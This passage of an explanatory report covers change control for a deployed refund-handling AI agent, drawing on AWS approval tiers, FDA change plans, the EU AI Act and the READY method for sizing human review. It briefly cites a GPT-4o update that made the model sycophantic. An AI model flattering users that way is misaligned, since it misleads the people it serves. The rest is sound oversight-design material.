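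The automated tests run first, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that fails them. AWS warns against requiring human sign-off for every change, because the queue slows the team down and encourages people to bypass sign-off. It also warns against approval steps with no pass criteria, because each approver then applies their own standard.

When an approver doesn't respond, AWS recommends passing the request to a backup, or approving it automatically if the risk is low. The lowest tier has no human approver, so a team has to decide for itself which requests to approve automatically. The refund shop would be unwise to do this for any request that affects payments.

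The tiers don't cover a supplier's change to a tool the agent already uses. A team could treat such a change as a new integration and have a colleague review it. But the approval process starts with a request, and nobody at the shop submits one when the payments provider changes a field. The shop's own tool checks, such as the recorded hashes and the $1 test refund, have to trigger the request.

AWS limits the lowest tier to edits that "can't materially alter agent behavior", but people can't always tell from the text whether a wording edit qualifies. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, changing a few words in the description of an invalid key often led GPT-5.6 Luna to retry with the wrong key. Most people would have considered that edit minor. It is safer to start such an edit in the lowest tier and move it up if the agent's tool calls change in the tests.

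### The FDA's change plans

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally has to apply to the FDA again before significantly modifying it. A company that regularly retrains the AI in its device could therefore have to apply repeatedly. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes with its application for the device. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application.

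FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, describes the plan's three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

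The plan is optional. If a manufacturer has one, then when a change is ready it checks that the plan lists the change, and that the work followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise, it has to check whether the ordinary rules require a new application.

This arrangement has an advantage over approving each change as it arrives, because people set the pass criteria before they see any results and before anyone presses them to release the update. Assessing combined effects is also sensible, because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 had each looked beneficial alone.

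Another FDA rule is worth copying because a similar rule for agents would catch a gradual decline. A manufacturer can seek clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. If each of five updates lowers an agent's success rate by one percentage point, the rate falls from 95% to 90%, although no version looks much worse than the one before. The shop can catch this by comparing every new version with the results it stored at the last full sign-off.

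The analogy fails because a device manufacturer makes its own changes and can describe them in advance, while the refund shop gets its model from a supplier, whose notice may describe the changes in only a few sentences. The shop can list "a new version of the same model" in its plan, but that description gives little detail about the change, so the shop has to rely almost entirely on the plan's tests to assess it.

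The FDA also reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the shop's managers would approve their own. They have an incentive to make it broad, because a broad plan saves them work later. The shop could ask someone outside the project, such as the facilitator of its tabletop exercise, to review the plan.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains when a later change requires another assessment. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both may have supported or contributed to the paper's series.

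A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The law then treats the system as new. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, says that a new operating system or software architecture may qualify. It exempts changes in systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined and assessed those changes beforehand.

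CERRE observes that companies have a strategic choice about how broadly to define their first assessment, because whether a later change is a substantial modification depends partly on what that assessment anticipated. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a tool for screening job applicants replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. A vendor that wrote only "we may update the model" in its assessment would have foreseen the update but not its effects. If that wording were enough, the vendor could claim to have foreseen any model. CERRE notes that even the exemption for learning systems covers only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment.

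Most office agents will never go through this process. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists the uses that can count as high-risk, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A refund agent would normally fall outside them, so it would have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. The shop's sign-off record can serve as the baseline instead, which is another reason to make it detailed.

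An office agent can still become high-risk without any technical change. If a company uses a general-purpose assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it takes on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds the legal position less clear when HR staff only use the assistant to summarise CVs. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, so companies have some time to find out what their staff use agents for.

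CERRE also cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of anything a substantial modification didn't affect. The same principle can limit how much of a runbook people review.

### READY: testing the agent together with its reviewers

All three answers depend on tests, but none of them specifies a test for an office agent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose one. Their method, called READY, comes from Scale AI, which hosted the second US government exercise. It asks how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability:

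1. The team sets a target for the agent and its human reviewers together.
2. It runs the agent on a set of cases and uses some of them to choose a rule for which results go to a person.
3. It fixes that rule and applies it to the remaining cases, which nobody used in choosing it.
4. The agent qualifies if the evidence supports the target with 95% confidence. An average just above the target is not enough.

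Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to search a patient's record and decide whether a CT scan had been followed by kidney injury within 48 hours. Each agent stated how confident it was, and results below a chosen level of confidence went to a clinician. The combined reliability is:

> reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy of review

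For the agent using GPT-5.5, clinicians would review 21.3% of cases. The published figures imply that the agent was right in about 82.8% of the rest. Assuming that clinicians are right in 90% of the cases they review, overall accuracy would be 0.787 × 0.828 + 0.213 × 0.90 = 0.843.

These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

| Model | Accuracy with no review | Share needing review | Reliability supported with 95% confidence | Qualified? |
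|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 32.5% | 81.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only because people review everything |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a true value below the target.

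The table also shows that a model swap can increase the amount of review an agent needs. Chatrath and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and one of its suggested replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex. A hospital with 1,000 audits a day would have needed 325 reviews instead of 213 after switching to GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had assumed that the newer model needed no more supervision, it would have had too few clinicians. For the agent to qualify, the reviewers would also have had to be right in at least 74% of cases instead of 66%. These results cover one kind of work, and GPT-5.6 Sol might need less review elsewhere.

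The hospital couldn't safely keep the old confidence threshold either. Agents used between five and 36 different confidence levels, and the Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. A threshold that sends the right cases to a person with one model may let nearly everything through with another. READY therefore requires a new run and a new qualification after any material change to the agent, harness, tools or kind of case. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the team can recalculate from the existing results.

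READY also requires a team that adjusts its review rule after seeing the final results to use fresh cases for the next attempt. The refund shop could easily break this requirement if a new model failed on its 200 old tickets and the engineers rewrote the instructions until it passed. The pass would show mainly that the instructions suit those 200 tickets, so the shop should keep a second set of tickets that nobody uses while making adjustments.

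The method would need changes before it suited refunds. In the clinical test, review happened after the agent had finished. By then a refund would already have gone out, so the shop would have to hold each doubtful one until a person approved it. The shop would also need a much higher reliability target, since 76% would mean about 690 wrong decisions among its 2,880 refunds a day. READY doesn't measure how quickly staff can stop the agent, so an agent could qualify with a useless runbook. Chatrath and colleagues also leave open how a team should decide when to requalify, the question the other three answers address.

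### Five changes to the refund agent

The next table applies the three published answers to the refund agent. The EU column imagines that the agent was high-risk.

| Change | AWS's tiers | A plan like the FDA's | The EU's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer rewords a polite phrase | Automated tests | Too minor to need a place in the plan | Routine if the agent behaves as before |
| The shop adopts a new model version | Technical and business approval | No new approval if the plan lists it and it passes | Substantial if unforeseen and it affects compliance |
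| The provider changes a field | Not mentioned | No new approval if the plan lists it and it passes | Substantial if unforeseen and it affects compliance |
| The shop raises the refund limit from $150 to $500 | Technical and business approval, as an increase in autonomy | New approval unless the plan lists it | Depends on compliance, since the purpose stays the same |
| The harness needs an urgent security patch | Not mentioned | No new approval if the plan lists it and it passes | Probably routine if it adds no new risk |

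None of these rules identifies which of the shop's four signatories has to act. The shop can have each person sign again when a change could invalidate what they accepted. For example, the payments manager accepted a possible loss, so she signs again when a change could increase it.

| Change | What the shop retests | Tabletop | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The 200 old tickets | No | Nobody, unless the agent's tool calls change |
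| New model | Old tickets, persuasive false claims, retries, refunds per hour and time to containment | Only the inject about wrong refunds | Payments manager, agent's owner and head of the on-call rota |
| Changed field | The tool checks, and every limit that uses the field | Only if staff would have to act differently | A colleague, plus the payments manager if the field affects money |
| Higher limit | Refusals above the new limit, hidden instructions and exposure | The injects about wrong refunds and hidden instructions | Payments manager, agent's owner and security engineer |
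| Security patch | 20 tickets, the payment limits and the emergency switch at once, and the rest the next day | Afterwards, if a step in the runbook changed | Two deputies for 24 hours, then the head of the on-call rota and the security engineer |

To judge the wording edit, the shop needs to know how much the agent's decisions vary without any change. It can run the signed version twice on the same 200 tickets. If those two runs reach different refund decisions on three tickets, then three differences between the signed and edited versions would not be a concern, but 15 would.

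A new model needs more than the 200 tickets, which are too few to detect a five-point fall reliably. It doesn't need a full tabletop, because the people, commands and access rights haven't changed and the participants would mostly repeat their earlier answers. But the inject about wrong refunds does need to be repeated. In the drill, the engineer spent 15 of the 35 minutes confirming that refunds were wrong, and a model that explains its decisions less clearly could make that slower. The security engineer doesn't have to sign again as long as the payments tool enforces the refund limits whichever model is running.

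The approval a changed field needs depends on what the field controls. If the provider adds an optional field for the refund reason, a colleague's review is enough. A change of units in the amount field, however, could cost the shop $4,455 on the first refund. If the shop discovers such a change after it has taken effect, the on-call engineer disables the refund tool before any discussion of sign-off.

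The higher limit looks like a convenience for customers with expensive orders. Suppose one refund in 20 now falls between $150 and $500, and that these average $300. The average refund rises from $45 to $57.75, and the planning failure costs:

> 70 refunds × 0.30 × $57.75 = about $1,213

That is above the $1,000 the payments manager accepted, although the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. She can accept the larger loss, keep the old limit, or ask the team to cut the time to containment to under 29 minutes.

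### An urgent patch at night

Suppose the shop learns at 02:00 that a flaw in its harness could let an outsider read the agent's payments key. Waiting for four signatures would leave the flaw open, but installing the patch untested could break the limits on refunds. The shop can avoid both risks by first using its emergency switch to turn off the refund tool and revoke the key. An outsider then has no working key to steal, and the engineer has time to test the patch.

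While the tool is off, the backlog grows because the night shift can handle only 24 of the 120 requests an hour. If the patch takes two hours, 192 customers are waiting. The shop's rules require the agent's owner and the payments manager to approve turning the tool back on. If both are asleep until 09:00, the backlog reaches 672, which exceeds the 480 the owner accepted. Each of them therefore needs a deputy who can approve a restart at night. The deputies' approval expires after 24 hours so that the full review isn't forgotten after the emergency.

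The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, offers a way to judge such a patch. According to CERRE, the test in draft guidance on the act is whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate, such as a new route for an attacker. The European Commission announced the finished guidance in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A patch that only closes the hole would be routine under a test like this. If the patch also changed how the harness retries failed calls, it could bring back the duplicate refunds the shop worked to prevent.

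The patch also makes the runbook's rollback target dangerous, because that target is the previous version of the harness, which contains the flaw. AWS recommends an automatic rollback when quality falls below a set threshold, so a drop in quality the next day could reinstall the flaw without anyone deciding to. The engineer has to change the rollback target before she turns the agent back on. If no safe earlier version exists, the runbook should say to switch off the refund tool instead.

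### When signing becomes a formality

People who sign too often may stop reading what they sign. Suppose the shop makes two wording edits a week, plus 12 tool changes, four new model versions and two permission changes a year. If each of these 122 changes needed four signatures, the managers would sign 488 times a year, mostly for edits that don't affect anything they accepted. Under the shop's rule, the managers would sign 21 times if three of the tool changes affected money. A colleague would also review all 12 tool changes.

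Fewer signatures make careful reading possible but don't guarantee it. Chatrath and colleagues cite research suggesting that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. A payments manager who receives 40 pages of test results is in a similar position. She needs one page showing the old and new exposure, the entries that changed, and any test that failed.

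The shop can test whether the payments manager checks change requests before signing them. Once or twice a year, someone outside the team submits a fake request that she should refuse, with an exposure of $1,400. If she signs it, the process has become a formality. The number of requests she refuses is a poorer measure, because the automated tests should stop most bad changes before she sees them.

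### What advance approval misses

Approving changes in advance further reduces the number of signatures, but it protects only against failures that someone thought to test for. If OpenAI had written its launch tests into a change plan a year earlier, the sycophantic GPT-4o update would still have passed, because those tests did not measure sycophancy.

A change that works as intended can still cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarms on the ward. The vendor of the first system updates it under an approved plan that covers only that system, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were validated on the old estimates, so the ward alarms may get worse even though the alarm system hasn't changed. The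 refund shop could have a similar problem if a fraud-detection program reads the agent's notes and a new model writes them differently. The shop's plan should list every system and team that uses the agent's output, and include a test for each.

Introducing the new model gradually can catch some of what the tests miss. If it handles 5% of tickets at first, it issues six refunds an hour, and the planning failure costs $81 an hour instead of $1,620. But the shop would have to adjust its returns check, because only one or two of the last 30 refunds would come from the new model and the alarm would almost never go off. If the shop counted the new model's refunds separately, the fifth wrong one would set off the alarm after a little under three hours. By the time the engineer responded 25 minutes later, the shop would have lost about $260.

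A slow failure would still get past the check, as it would in normal service. The shop also can't run a trial if it requests its model by an alias, because every ticket goes to the new version at once when the alias is updated. Its advance approval should cover only changes it can introduce gradually and reverse. If a supplier makes a change without asking, the only step the shop can safely approve in advance is switching off the refund tool.
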